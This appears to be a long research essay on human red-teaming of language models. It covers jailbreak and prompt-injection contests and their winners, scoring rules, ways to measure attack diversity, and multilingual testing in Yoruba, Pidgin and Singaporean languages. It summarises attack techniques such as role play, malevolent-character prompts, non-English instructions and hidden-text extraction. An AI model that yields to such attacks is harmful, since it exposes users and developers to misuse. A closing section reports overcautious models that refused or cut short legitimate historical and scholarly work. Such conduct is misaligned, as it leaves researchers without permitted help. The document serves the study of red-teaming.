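| Pangea, March 2025 | 1,000+ people, 329,000+ prompts | $10,000 | Secret phrases | Pangea |

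None of these sources relates results to participants' education. The datasheet for Schulhoff and colleagues' dataset lists no field for education, and about 93% of the prompts come from an online practice area where everyone was anonymous. The organisers' summary of the 2023 DEF CON contest reports that role play, requests for stories and an air of authority worked well, but doesn't link these methods to the people who used them. Anthropic names its winners but doesn't mention what any of them studied.

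Later contests offered more money and often had a different target. Learn Prompting's *Announcing HackAPrompt 2.0* (2025) promised a two-month contest with $100,000 in prizes and five tracks for different skill levels. When the contest opened with OpenAI as a sponsor, Learn Prompting's *NEW* announced $50,000 for a track on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive dangers and $60,000 for one that included AI agents. The announcements don't mention recording entrants' education. They do sort entrants by skill, and it would be useful if the organisers published that information with the results.

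Gray Swan, the company that attacked GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, runs contests continuously. It says it has paid entrants more than $350,000 and has over 6,600 members. In one of its contests, people tried to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. According to NIST, the US standards agency, its AI testing centre, CAISI, analysed the results with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes another public contest against agents, in which entrants tried 1.8 million prompt injections in a month and over 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30.

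These contests provide much evidence about how well agents resist attack, but less about writers. This is because they focus on prompt injection and because their totals, like those of the contest Nasr and colleagues analysed, combine the efforts of many entrants.

### Valen Tagliabue and other winners

According to HackAPrompt's homepage, Valen Tagliabue began red teaming in 2023 with a background in psychology and won first place in HackAPrompt 1.0. Schulhoff and colleagues also list him as a winner, affiliated with the University of Milan. He won as part of a team, and the team's report doesn't separate his contribution from his teammates'.

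The team worked mostly by hand, spending days on trial and error. In its report, the team credited "diverse backgrounds and thought processes" and preferred creativity, observation and logic to automation. It did use a program at the end to shorten its solution to the hardest puzzle that anyone solved.

Tagliabue then competed alone, and Anthropic lists him as the first person to pass all eight levels of its 2025 challenge. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, won the prize for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked on every question. HackAPrompt credits Tagliabue on its homepage with first place in the whole competition and more than $23,000 in winnings, which is hard to reconcile with the $10,000 that Anthropic offered the first person to pass every level.

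Anthropic's version is still impressive. HackerOne, which co-organised the contest, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that two of the four successful entrants used several different jailbreaks. By elimination, Tagliabue was one of these two, so he had to keep finding new approaches as the questions changed. That may take more versatility than finding one trick that always works.

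His research since then has also drawn on psychology. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they preferred with what they chose in a virtual environment. They also gave the models a wellbeing questionnaire, with items on autonomy and purpose in life, and checked whether rewording the prompts changed the answers. An interest in how wording affects answers would be useful to a red teamer, but this research doesn't show that his training explains his success in contests.

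His record shows that someone can become a leading attacker without starting in computer security. It is weaker evidence for the value of humanities expertise, since psychology is usually classed as a social science.

Contestants with technical backgrounds also did well. Joey Melo, a professional ethical hacker, had the top score in all three rooms of Pangea's contest, and IT Brew's *Cybersecurity tester Joey Melo wants to break your AI with a prompt* (2025) reports that the company then hired him. At DEF CON in 2023, Ben Bowman, a cybersecurity student, briefly led the field on what he said was his first time using AI. HackAPrompt's second-placed team built its own testing software and tried 22,000 prompts on one of the three models. The team produced the shortest solutions to nearly every puzzle but lost overall to Tagliabue's team, which had a much better answer to the ninth.

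Some winners' backgrounds are unknown. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) identifies the winner, who competed alone, only by a username. It is also unclear how many of the 621 participants, who formed 224 teams, were linguists.

Without knowing who entered, it's easy to read too much into a single winner. Imagine five contests in which one entrant in ten has a non-technical degree, and background makes no difference to the results. The chance that at least one of the five winners has such a degree is

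1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

or 41%. A person who does well twice, as Tagliabue did, is probably skilled rather than lucky. But to credit his discipline, organisers would need to know how other people with the same training got on, including those who gave up on the first evening.

### Practice or discipline?

Practice could explain the winners' success better than their degrees do. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) looked at how skill varied among entrants in a ten-day capture-the-flag contest, in which players earn points by extracting hidden text. HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran the contest, which had 11 challenges, in September 2025.

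Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one challenge. Of these, 98% solved the introductory challenge, but only 34% solved the last, which required several steps. Bozdemir and colleagues describe a core of elite players and "a broad long tail" of less experienced ones.

Seventy-two people, a third of the active players, solved all 11 challenges, so the elite wasn't especially small. The median active player solved 10. However, the researchers counted people as active only if they had solved at least one challenge. The success rates therefore leave out anyone who tried but solved nothing, which partly explains why the introductory challenge looks so easy. The 72 who solved everything were 14% of everyone who registered.

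The final challenge separated entrants sharply. All 124 who had solved at least ten challenges attempted it, and 73 succeeded. Of the 93 who had solved fewer, 46 attempted it and one succeeded.

Practice would produce this pattern, but so would a computing degree, persistence or free time. The organisers' logs record times, attempts and solutions, but not education or earlier experience. Bozdemir and colleagues suggest two explanations for slow first solutions: a divide between experienced practitioners and newcomers, and differences in when people joined. The second is more convincing, because half of the people who opened a challenge had their first solution within about 19 minutes of opening it.

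Winners' accounts of other contests give some support to the idea that practice helps. Tagliabue's team kept track of failed attempts and near misses. HackAPrompt's third-placed team routinely made small changes and checked whether an attack still worked. The winner of Microsoft's contest found that building up prompts gradually worked better than starting with large, complicated ones. Psychology students learn to change one thing at a time in an experiment, programmers do the same when debugging, and poets may do something similar when revising a line. Several kinds of training could therefore prepare someone for this work, and people with none of them might learn it through repeated attempts.

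Bowman's brief lead shows that practice isn't always necessary, at least for simple tasks. ITSPmagazine, a podcast network, reports that Sander Schulhoff, HackAPrompt's organiser, noticed many beginners at AI red-teaming events and thought traditional red teamers might be unfamiliar with AI. Practice in ordinary computer security may therefore not transfer completely.

An organiser could learn much more by adding two questions to the registration form, asking what entrants had studied and how many hours they had spent attacking models. If security graduates solved nine challenges on average and literature graduates six, the gap might disappear among people with equal practice. It might also grow, if the literature graduates who entered were unusually keen and had practised more.

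### How rules choose the winners

HackAPrompt's scoring shows how much a rule can affect the kind of writing that wins. The organisers wanted short attacks, so they penalised length. An entrant's score on each puzzle was

difficulty × (10,000 − length in tokens)

with the result doubled if the target was ChatGPT. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads. The general formula in Schulhoff and colleagues' paper has 100,000 in place of 10,000, but their worked example and the entrants' actual scores use the smaller number.

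Tagliabue's team first solved the ninth puzzle with a text of more than 4,000 tokens. The team eventually cut this to 227 tokens, which earned 2 × 9 × (10,000 − 227), or 175,914 points. A novelist who achieved the same result with a 3,000-token story would have scored 126,000. Poets are used to cutting words, but they don't usually count in tokens, and a program can test cuts thousands of times faster.

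The rules also required an exact phrase, and the winning team spent much of its effort on the ninth puzzle stopping ChatGPT from adding a full stop to it. The team wrote its instructions in Chinese because the model misread alphabetic scripts under the puzzle's restrictions. The team found that ChatGPT's translations worked better than Google Translate's, then trimmed the Chinese by hand and later with a program. Knowing how writing systems differ was useful, but the team could get the translation from a machine.

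DEF CON's 2023 rules favoured speed. A participant with 50 minutes had little reason to develop a subtle character when a quick trick could earn the same points. The choice of task also affected the results. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives success rates of 76% for faulty mathematics, 61% for errors about geography and 45% for errors about law. Some historical errors took no historian to produce or recognise. NPR correspondent Shannon Bond, whose story Michigan Public republished, got one chatbot to describe a Great Depression in 1992 and another to invent a meeting between Abraham Lincoln and George Washington.

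CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* identifies Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at the Georgetown University technology policy centre, as one of the winners of the 2024 contest. In his own account for CSET, he describes earning his first bounty with an attack that used Japanese and Korean. On the second day, the organisers began requiring entries to be in English because the judges had difficulty grading such languages.

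After that, an entrant who knew how Korean speakers phrase an indirect request could no longer earn anything for showing that the model misunderstood one, even though the failure would still have mattered to Korean users. The rule reflected which languages the judges could read, so the contest's results can't show how much multilingual testers would have found.

Shea-Blymyer went on to win the grand prize for the best single submission, this time in English. He first got OLMo to agree with common misconceptions about the law. This worked well, but he had to read each answer closely to check that it was wrong. He then asked about laws that didn't exist, so any confident summary had to be invented. The judges wanted statistics and asked for 20 different prompts, and the second approach made the statistics much easier to collect. His finding led to a warning in OLMo's documentation that the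 model might give professional advice by accident and couldn't replace a qualified adviser.

Shea-Blymyer attributes his win mainly to understanding that the judges wanted a general flaw in the model rather than another jailbreak. He learned this partly by talking to an organiser and reading what the organiser recommended. He also credits a general knowledge of what language models can do and a sense of how their failures might hurt people. A philosopher might have been quick to distinguish a vulnerability from a flaw, but an auditor might have been just as quick. Shea-Blymyer thinks companies need subject experts, such as lawyers, to design tests and judge the answers.

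Language counted for more in a contest run by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a first edition, launched in late 2024, in which people from nine Asian countries tested models for harmful stereotypes in English and regional languages. In the 2026 edition, more than 80 participants from 14 countries looked for leaks of private data instead. A translator would have had more to contribute to the first edition than to the second, where a security specialist probably had the advantage.

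## Does a more varied team find more varied failures?

A contest's totals don't show whether two entrants found different failures or the same one. People from different places seem to notice different failures, at least in image generators, but nobody appears to have tested whether people from different academic disciplines do.

### Varied attacks, one failure

Researchers measure attack diversity in several ways, and each can mislead:

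| Measure | What researchers compare | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The words that attacks share | A thesaurus can make one attack look like many |
| Embedding distance | Lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts, with similar texts getting similar numbers | Differences in topic or style can hide a shared method |
| Coverage | The types of risk, languages or places that the attacks touch | One trick may work in every category |
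| Distinct failures | The problems a developer would have to repair separately | Someone has to decide which problems are separate |

Suppose testers ask the imaginary bookshop's chatbot, in Latin, to reveal the endings of 100 detective novels. The questions name different characters and crimes, so they would score as varied in wording and probably in embedding distance. But if the chatbot answers them all because its safety training never covered Latin, the testers have found one failure.

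*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers. Some workers reused one sentence and changed only two words, which let them finish more paid tasks in the time. With 20 choices for each word, a worker could make 400 attacks from one idea. People who reuse public datasets have noticed similar repetition. One researcher interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues said that BeaverTails, a well-known dataset, lists more than 100 harmful actions, but that most of its sentences reword the same ones.

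Organisers can reward variety directly. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 public contest to find innocent-looking requests that made image generators produce harmful pictures. Each entry earned up to one point based on five raters' votes. The organisers then multiplied each entrant's total by a creativity score, which measured how widely their entries ranged over different meanings and kinds of failure. Still, one entrant supplied about 37% of the entries, so one person can largely determine how varied a dataset looks.

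A later project, *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025), used the contest's entries to test how far a machine could extend human ideas. Four language models rewrote 1,000 of the entries using seven strategies drawn from the contestants' accounts. The 27,650 new requests succeeded about as often as the originals, and they mentioned 535 places, compared with 58 in the originals.

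That increase is less impressive than it looks, because the new set was almost 28 times as large and one of the seven strategies was to replace one place with another. The extra places are valuable if the developer has to correct an image generator's stereotypes country by country, but if one change to the training corrects them all, the 535 places are mostly examples of the same failure.

Reporting several measures side by side helps. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for an automated attacker. It separately reports how many unique confirmed failures the attacker finds per unit of time, how severe they are, how many risk categories they fall into, how reliably they recur and how far they differ from known attacks.

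Coverage also depends on what organisers ask testers to do. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, used embeddings to sort conversations from four sources into 20 clusters. Three sources were red-teaming exercises (its own, Anthropic's and the 2023 DEF CON contest), and the fourth was ordinary conversations in which users had flagged a bad answer. DEF CON's organisers had set mathematics as a task, and the contest supplied 359 of the 437 conversations in the mathematics cluster. Ordinary users supplied 426 of the 438 conversations in the cluster about software and image analysis, and the three exercises together supplied the other 12.

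Part of that gap arose because the Google testers couldn't upload documents, which ordinary users might do. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that embeddings can reflect a model's style as well as the subject. Still, a developer who wants a wider search should probably check the instructions and the software before concluding that the team is too uniform.

### The weaker tester who adds more

Suppose Tester A, a technical red teamer, finds 40 failures in a model. The developer wants a second tester and tries out a linguist and another technical red teamer with training similar to Tester A's. Neither sees Tester A's list.

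| | Technical red teamer | Linguist |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found | 42 | 25 |
| Already on Tester A's list | 34 | 15 |
| Unique finds | 8 | 10 |
| Total for the pair | 48 | 50 |

The linguist is a much weaker tester but adds more failures to the list, ten compared with the technical red teamer's eight. This doesn't settle whom to hire, because the eight would matter more if they included detailed help with a weapon and the ten were minor. The difference of two could also be luck.

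The overlap between two testers also gives a rough idea of how many failures nobody has found. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch some more. If half of the second catch has marks, they conclude that they marked about half of the fish in the lake. For two testers, the estimate is

estimated total = first tester's failures × second tester's failures ÷ failures both found

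For Tester A and the technical red teamer, this gives 40 × 42 ÷ 34, or about 49. For Tester A and the linguist, it gives 40 × 25 ÷ 15, or about 67.

The two estimates lead to different decisions. The first pair found 48 of an estimated 49 failures, so its search looks almost finished, and a developer might stop paying for it. The second pair found 50 of an estimated 67 and seems to have missed about a quarter of them. But both pairs tested the same model, so the first estimate must be too low, because Tester A and the linguist found 50 failures between them.

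### What a high overlap can hide

The method assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a failure Tester A found is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second search. This assumption fails when both testers have the same training, because they try the same well-known jailbreaks, use the same tools and overlook the same things. Their lists overlap heavily because they searched the same part of the model's behaviour, and the formula then gives a low estimate of how many failures remain.

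Suppose a model has 100 failures, of which 50 are obvious to technical red teamers and 50 are subtle. Two technical red teamers each find 80% of the obvious ones and 4% of the subtle ones, or 42 failures. On average, they have about 32 in common. The estimate is 42 × 42 ÷ 32, or about 55, instead of 100.

A mixed pair can cause the opposite error. If a linguist finds 20% of the obvious failures and 30% of the subtle ones, she finds 25 in total and shares about 8.6 on average with either technical red teamer. The estimate becomes 42 × 25 ÷ 8.6, or about 122. People with opposite strengths find too few of the same failures, so the formula overestimates the total. The 67 in the earlier example could be too high for this reason.

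The usual margin of error doesn't reveal the problem. Chapman's correction, a standard adjustment for small counts, gives estimates of 49 (95% range roughly 47 to 52) and 66 (roughly 51 to 81) for the two pairs. The estimate of 49 is certainly wrong, yet it looks much more precise.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, shows the same danger where the right answer was known. He used capture-recapture to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from three incomplete logs. Under favourable conditions, the 95% range contained the true number about 95% of the time. He then made the logs lose more of the actions that one of them could never record. With a fifth more loss, the range contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, though it was barely wider. Failures that every technical red teamer tends to miss could mislead a developer in the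 same way.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after people inspect a program or its documents, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. The method looks unreliable for a pair of testers. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of it was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report underestimates, which they attribute to assumptions that software work doesn't fully meet.

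A developer can safely treat the number of distinct failures found as a minimum. Repeated findings from two similar testers are a poor reason to end a search. A cheap check is to bring in someone with different training for a few days and see how many of the failures they find are new.

### Culture, language and discipline

Testers may differ in demographic background, languages spoken and field of study. These differences often occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one helped a tester find a failure. If an engineer who grew up in Kano notices that a chatbot has misunderstood a Hausa proverb, she probably noticed because of her upbringing and language, not her degree. If a literature graduate from Kano noticed the same mistake, the developer might wrongly credit the study of literature.

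The early exercises collected too little information to separate these influences. Of the 324 crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 study, 115 answered a survey, and 74 of those had at least a college degree. The published results give degree level but not subject. The survey was anonymous, so Ganguli and colleagues couldn't connect anyone's background with their attacks. They found that some people were much better at the work than others and that about 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so a crowd of 324 may be much less varied in practice than its membership suggests.

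In the same study, Anthropic's staff found a kind of attack that was absent from the crowdworkers' published data. Testing informally, they got harmful output by having a model play a malevolent character. The trick is literary, but the staff may have found it only because they knew the models far better than the crowdworkers did.

Weidinger and colleagues ran a more direct test of demographic background. They had 225 people in the United States hold 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. In some, the testers had to get the chatbot to produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, defined by race, gender or both. Members of the group made half of those attacks, and outsiders made the rest.

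Group membership made no clear difference to how often attacks succeeded. Insiders got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and any rule in 41%, compared with 29% and 35% for outsiders. Either difference could easily be due to chance. Background did affect how people judged the results. Annotators from the targeted group thought the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for other annotators. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, too close to show a difference. For the two rules combined, the study's text reports 45% and 30%, but its table gives 39% instead of 30%, which fits the separate results better.

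This is the best evidence that a tester's identity matters less for attacking than for judging, but the researchers compared success rates, and two groups can succeed equally often while finding different failures. The researchers also told testers which rule to break, which group to target and how aggressive to be, which left them less room to follow their own ideas. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that such instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise.

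The strongest evidence that different people find different failures comes from red teaming image generators. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. Their 524 identified participants submitted 26,139 harmful images with the prompts that produced them. The researchers modelled their software closely on that of the 2023 contest so that they could compare the results.

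Many of the failures would be hard to notice from California. Participants in Nigeria objected to a picture of a cat's eye because cats are associated with witchcraft. In Ghana, someone asked for a picture of a surgeon from the Ewe people performing a heart operation and got a white man operating on a sheep. In Punjab, a request for Diwali produced images of Holi, a different festival. Participants in each of the four regions used between 25 and 55 languages in their requests, compared with 21 in the contest.

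Other comparisons with the contest are less convincing. Only 83 requests appear in both datasets, but two people rarely write the same sentence even when they have the same idea. Culturally specific terms were more common in the contest, appearing in 74% of its requests compared with 58% of the new ones. However, the contest's cultural references leaned heavily towards art, while the new ones more often concerned food, places, ritual and social life.

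The two groups also worked under different conditions. The university participants attended workshops on AI safety, received daily guidance from supervisors and could earn money or other rewards. Every month the researchers gave the supervisors examples of novel entries to follow and repetitive ones to avoid. The feedback also stressed that participants should draw on their own lives. The 2023 contestants had a leaderboard and a chance to publish, and they attacked a different mix of image generators. Some of the extra variety probably came from the coaching, which a developer could also offer to its existing testers.

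The study also doesn't show that a humanities education helps. Rastogi and colleagues don't relate the failures participants found to their fields of study, and their partner in Karnataka was an engineering college. Participants there noticed that an image generator dressed performers of Yakshagana, a regional form of dance drama, in generic classical dance costumes. It also drew the elephant-headed god Ganesha in place of Vishnu's boar-headed form. A scholar of Indian theatre or religion would have noticed these mistakes, but people at an engineering college who had grown up with the stories apparently would too.

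The clearest sign that discipline affects what people test comes from within computer science. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed dataset researchers, and the two who treated red teaming as detecting bad content, not as a search, had backgrounds in language technology. Both studied multi-turn conversations, which only one of the others did. Two people are far too few to prove anything, but training might well lead testers to different parts of a model's behaviour before they write any attacks.

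No published study seems to have compared humanities-trained testers with technical red teamers under equal conditions. People who recruit poets or historians rely on plausible reasoning and a few suggestive cases.

### The experiment nobody has run

A developer or a government institute could find out with an experiment modelled on the invented example. Technical red teamers would first test a set of models and list the failures of each. New testers would then attack the same models without seeing the lists. Some would be technical red teamers, and others would have degrees in subjects such as literature, history or linguistics. The main outcome would be the number of unique finds each new tester added.

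The experiment needs a third group of new testers with training in neither field, such as accountants or nurses, because any outsider may notice things that a group of similar specialists has stopped seeing. If the accountants found as many new failures as the historians, the developer would have a reason to hire outsiders, but no special reason to hire historians.

Although researchers can't randomly assign degrees, they can randomly assign testers to targets. The targets should include tasks that might suit each group, such as false claims about history, long conversations with a companion chatbot, prompt injection and help with fraud. Without random assignment, the historians might all choose history, and the results would show only that people find more failures in subjects they know. The groups should also have a similar mix of languages and home countries, so that failures a tester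 finds because she speaks Hausa aren't attributed to her degree.

All the testers would need the same access, tools and hours. Practice is harder to equalise, because technical red teamers may have spent years attacking models. The researchers could give everyone the same ten-hour course on a model outside the experiment, record their earlier experience and compare people with similar amounts. Testers should spend half of their testing time on multi-turn attacks, where a dramatist's advantage is most likely to appear.

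Meta has already measured finds by the hour. *Llama 2* (2023), its report on the model of that name, gives the average number of requests per person per hour that drew a forbidden answer. For one version, this average fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and repair. But it includes every successful request, so four wordings of one attack would count as four. The new experiment should count distinct failures instead.

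Two people who don't know which tester found which failure could group the reports, counting attacks as one failure if a single fix would probably stop them all. The developer could check a sample by training the model against one attack in a group and seeing whether the others still work. Testers should repeat each successful attack several times, because an attack that worked only by luck is a less useful finding. It would be sensible to exclude failures the developer's automated attacks had already found, because a person adds nothing by finding them again.

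A separate panel would rate severity without knowing the tester's group. An assistant could rewrite each report in the same plain style so that the writing didn't reveal the tester's background. The blinding would be imperfect for long conversations, which raters may have to read in full. The choice of panel would also affect the ratings. In the 2023 image contest, participants labelled 407 of their entries as stereotypes or bias, but a majority of the five professional raters agreed for only three images. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's own backgrounds strongly affect what they see as a stereotype, and they note that the raters were probably less varied than the contestants. Engineers might dismiss most of what a historian found, and historians might exaggerate its importance, so the researchers should include both on the panel and publish their ratings separately.

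The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose new technical red teamers add eight failures each on average and humanities-trained testers add ten, as in the example. If the numbers vary from person to person no more than random counts usually do, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold requires about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (8 + 10) ÷ (10 − 8)² ≈ 35

testers in each group. Real testers vary much more than that, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. If the variance were twice as large, each group would need about 70.

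The experiment would involve 280 people, with 70 technical red teamers making the first lists and 70 new testers in each of the three groups. At eight hours each, they would spend 2,240 hours attacking models. Weidinger and colleagues used 1,614 hours of red teaming and about as many for judging the results, so a large developer could run an experiment of this size. The bigger risk is choosing models that are too hard to break. At the later rate for Llama 2, eight hours would produce three or four successful requests per person, and probably fewer distinct failures, so the researchers would need to give testers more time or choose weaker targets.

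## Which failures take interpretation to recognise?

The experiment that nobody has run would need people to decide which outputs were failures, which is sometimes easy. In Singapore's 2026 red teaming challenge, participants tried to make apps reveal hidden text, so anyone could tell whether an attack had worked, whatever language it was in. The language did greatly affect how hard the failure was to cause. IMDA reports that one participant spent more than an hour trying 58 techniques to get the text out of an app in English, while one simple question in Khmer got it immediately. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that the weaknesses were generally more pronounced in regional languages.

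The first Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, in 2024, looked for stereotypes, which are hard to spot. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) includes a dialogue that a model wrote about three Singaporean men in prison for gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model named the gambler Kok Wei, the drinker Siva and the drug user Razif. Nothing the men say is offensive, but Singaporeans would recognise the names as Chinese, Indian and Malay. The tester objected that the model had given each man the vice stereotypically associated with his ethnic group.

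### What the reader has to know

Recognising other failures also takes knowledge that isn't in the output. The Thai term in the first row comes from IMDA's report, and the other examples are invented.

| Failure | Example | What the reader has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Coded insult | A travel chatbot calls Thailand "Kalaland" | The name means "coconut shell land" and mocks Thais as narrow-minded |
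| Irony | A summary of passengers' comments lists "another triumph for our punctual railway" as praise | The train was two hours late |
| False history | A letter supposedly from 1850 mentions "my teenagers" | The word is from the twentieth century |
| Mistranslation | A French sign pointing to a *librairie* becomes a sign pointing to a library | A *librairie* is a bookshop |
| Dialect prejudice | A chatbot recommends easy books to someone who writes in Nigerian Pidgin | What it recommends when someone asks the same thing in standard English |

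Dialect prejudice is the hardest of these failures to catch, because each answer may look helpful on its own. A tester has to think of comparing answers to the same request written in different dialects.

Two competent readers can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose the imaginary bookshop forbids its chatbot to belittle local authors. A customer asks about a novel by one of them, and the chatbot replies, "It's quite good." An American annotator passes the answer, because Americans usually take "quite good" to mean very good. A British annotator fails it, because in Britain the phrase often means only fairly good. More training wouldn't resolve the disagreement, since each annotator is right about how a different set of customers would read the reply. If the shop is in Leeds, it should use the British label.

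Some experts now test whether models notice such double meanings. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) collects 236 questions from linguists, philosophers and literary scholars, each with an ideal answer. In one, a speaker promises a lot of backstory and a friend replies, "Drop the lore man." The friend could be asking to hear the backstory or to be spared it, and a model gets full marks only if it explains both readings.

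### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested six models with harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They started with 400 requests in English, 100 for each of four types of harm: hate and abuse, harmful instructions, political manipulation, and cultural stereotypes. They adapted 172 of these from existing datasets and wrote the other 228 to cover situations specific to Nigeria. All the attacks were single-turn and stated their harmful aim openly.

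A native Yoruba linguist corrected Google Translate's draft translation of the requests. Pidgin is mainly a spoken language without standard spelling, so a native speaker translated the requests into it from scratch. Two native speakers of each language then marked whether each answer in a sample of 2,160 was harmful and whether the model had understood the request.

| Model | Attack success rate: English | Yoruba | Pidgin | Requests understood: English | Yoruba | Pidgin |
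|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 68% | 28% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 50% | 72% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 74% | 31% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 82% | 8% | 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 99% | 8% | 87% |

Anyanwu and colleagues write that attack success rates rose for most models in the Nigerian languages. That is true of Pidgin, where rates rose for four of the six models, but in Yoruba they rose for only two. The low Yoruba rates mostly don't show that the models are safe. Qwen3 32B gave harmful answers to only 1% of the Yoruba requests because it understood only 8% of them. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes just repeated the request, and Aya 101 sometimes repeated a greeting over and over. A developer who couldn't read Yoruba and saw only the 1% rate might think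 Qwen3 32B was very safe.

GPT-4o mini had a more serious problem. It refused 47% of the requests in English and 1% in Yoruba. Among the answers it didn't refuse to give, the harmful share rose only from 34% to 41%. If it had still refused 47% of the Yoruba requests, its attack success rate would have been about

0.53 × 41% ≈ 22%

instead of 41%. Most of the increase therefore came from lost refusals, which a keyword search in Yoruba could have detected.

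Stereotypes required more interpretation from the judges, who had to decide, for example, whether a flattering generalisation about an ethnic group was also a stereotype. Stereotype attacks succeeded 44% of the time in Pidgin and 26% in English, while the rates for the other three types differed by five percentage points or less. Nearly all of the increase from English to Pidgin was in the type of harm that depends most on knowing the society.

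This study seems to have relied mostly on native speakers' knowledge of their languages. A linguist improved the Yoruba requests, but Anyanwu and colleagues describe the judges only as native speakers and don't credit a linguist with the Pidgin translation. They also didn't compare trained linguists with other speakers. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

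### Singapore's experts

IMDA ran the 2024 challenge with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI. IMDA brought 54 people to Singapore and describes them as experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. Before the event, they listed the stereotypes that mattered most in their own countries. Indian participants put caste first, and Vietnamese participants raised prejudice against the young. IMDA had started from an American dataset that covers neither, so the experts improved the test by naming them.

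Testers then spent half a day acting as ordinary users of four models. They flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and annotators accepted 1,335 of these, or 60%. Asking for flattering generalisations often exposed bias better than asking for insulting ones. A model might refuse to name the Korean region with the ugliest people but readily name the one with the prettiest.

In a follow-up online contest, 308 participants flagged 3,104 answers, and annotators accepted 1,887 of them (61%). IMDA doesn't describe these participants as experts, yet the acceptance rate was just as high as for the experts. The comparison is rough, because the online group came from only seven of the nine countries and had 12 days. Still, it suggests that people without special training can recognise stereotypes about their own societies.

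IMDA's experts may not all have been humanities scholars, either. According to the University of Tokyo (2024), Japan's six participants came from that university, Kyoto University, a research centre for language models, the country's AI safety institute and a deep learning association. Some presumably knew more about AI than about linguistics.

In one Thai exchange, a tester told a model that an idiom about an old hen and a mother snakehead fish describes a stubborn old woman. The model repeated this false definition. IMDA's report explains that people often use the idiom for someone with cleverness or expertise gained through experience. The report's machine translation, however, renders the tester's Thai word for "stubborn" as "cunning and crafty", so someone reading only the English would miss that the model was copying the tester. Noticing this takes a Thai speaker, though not necessarily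 a linguist.

### When models are too cautious

A tester can also fail to recognise excessive caution. Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson describe researchers who wanted a poster titled "GenAI and Genocide Studies", but the AI system flagged "genocide" as inappropriate and suggested "G Studies". In another example, Google's Gemini Advanced stopped partway through digitising a Nazi document. They argue that such filters can leave gaps in historical knowledge, and that humanities scholars should therefore serve on red teams and oversight boards. They also want developers to publish their filtering criteria and let verified researchers override the filters.

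These are anecdotes, and Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson admit that nobody knows how much suppression occurs. One large study suggests that outright refusal is rare, at least for questions about books. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models 17 questions about each of 400 books. Half were books that people had tried to remove from American schools or libraries, such as *Lolita* and *Beloved*. The models refused to answer 30 of the 40,800 questions (0.07%).

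Warnings also appeared in 45% of answers about the challenged books and 33% of answers about the others. The models mentioned sexual content in 88% of answers about the challenged books, although the researchers estimate that only about 65% of those books contain any. They also mentioned it in 45% of answers about the other books, of which only about 5% contain any. The models seem to bring up sex too often whatever the book. This explanation is simpler than Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the models exaggerate a real association between challenged books and sex, and it fits their figures better. The researchers found mentions of sexual content by searching for keywords, so they may also have counted answers saying that a novel has none.

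The study doesn't really test the complaint from Leeds, because asking a model about *Lolita* is different from asking it to translate a chapter. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) comes closer, since courts also need faithful versions of disturbing texts. It distinguishes four kinds of excessive caution in summaries and translations: refusing, adding a disclaimer, moralising, and sanitising, which means leaving out or softening explicit details. It mainly analyses the first two.

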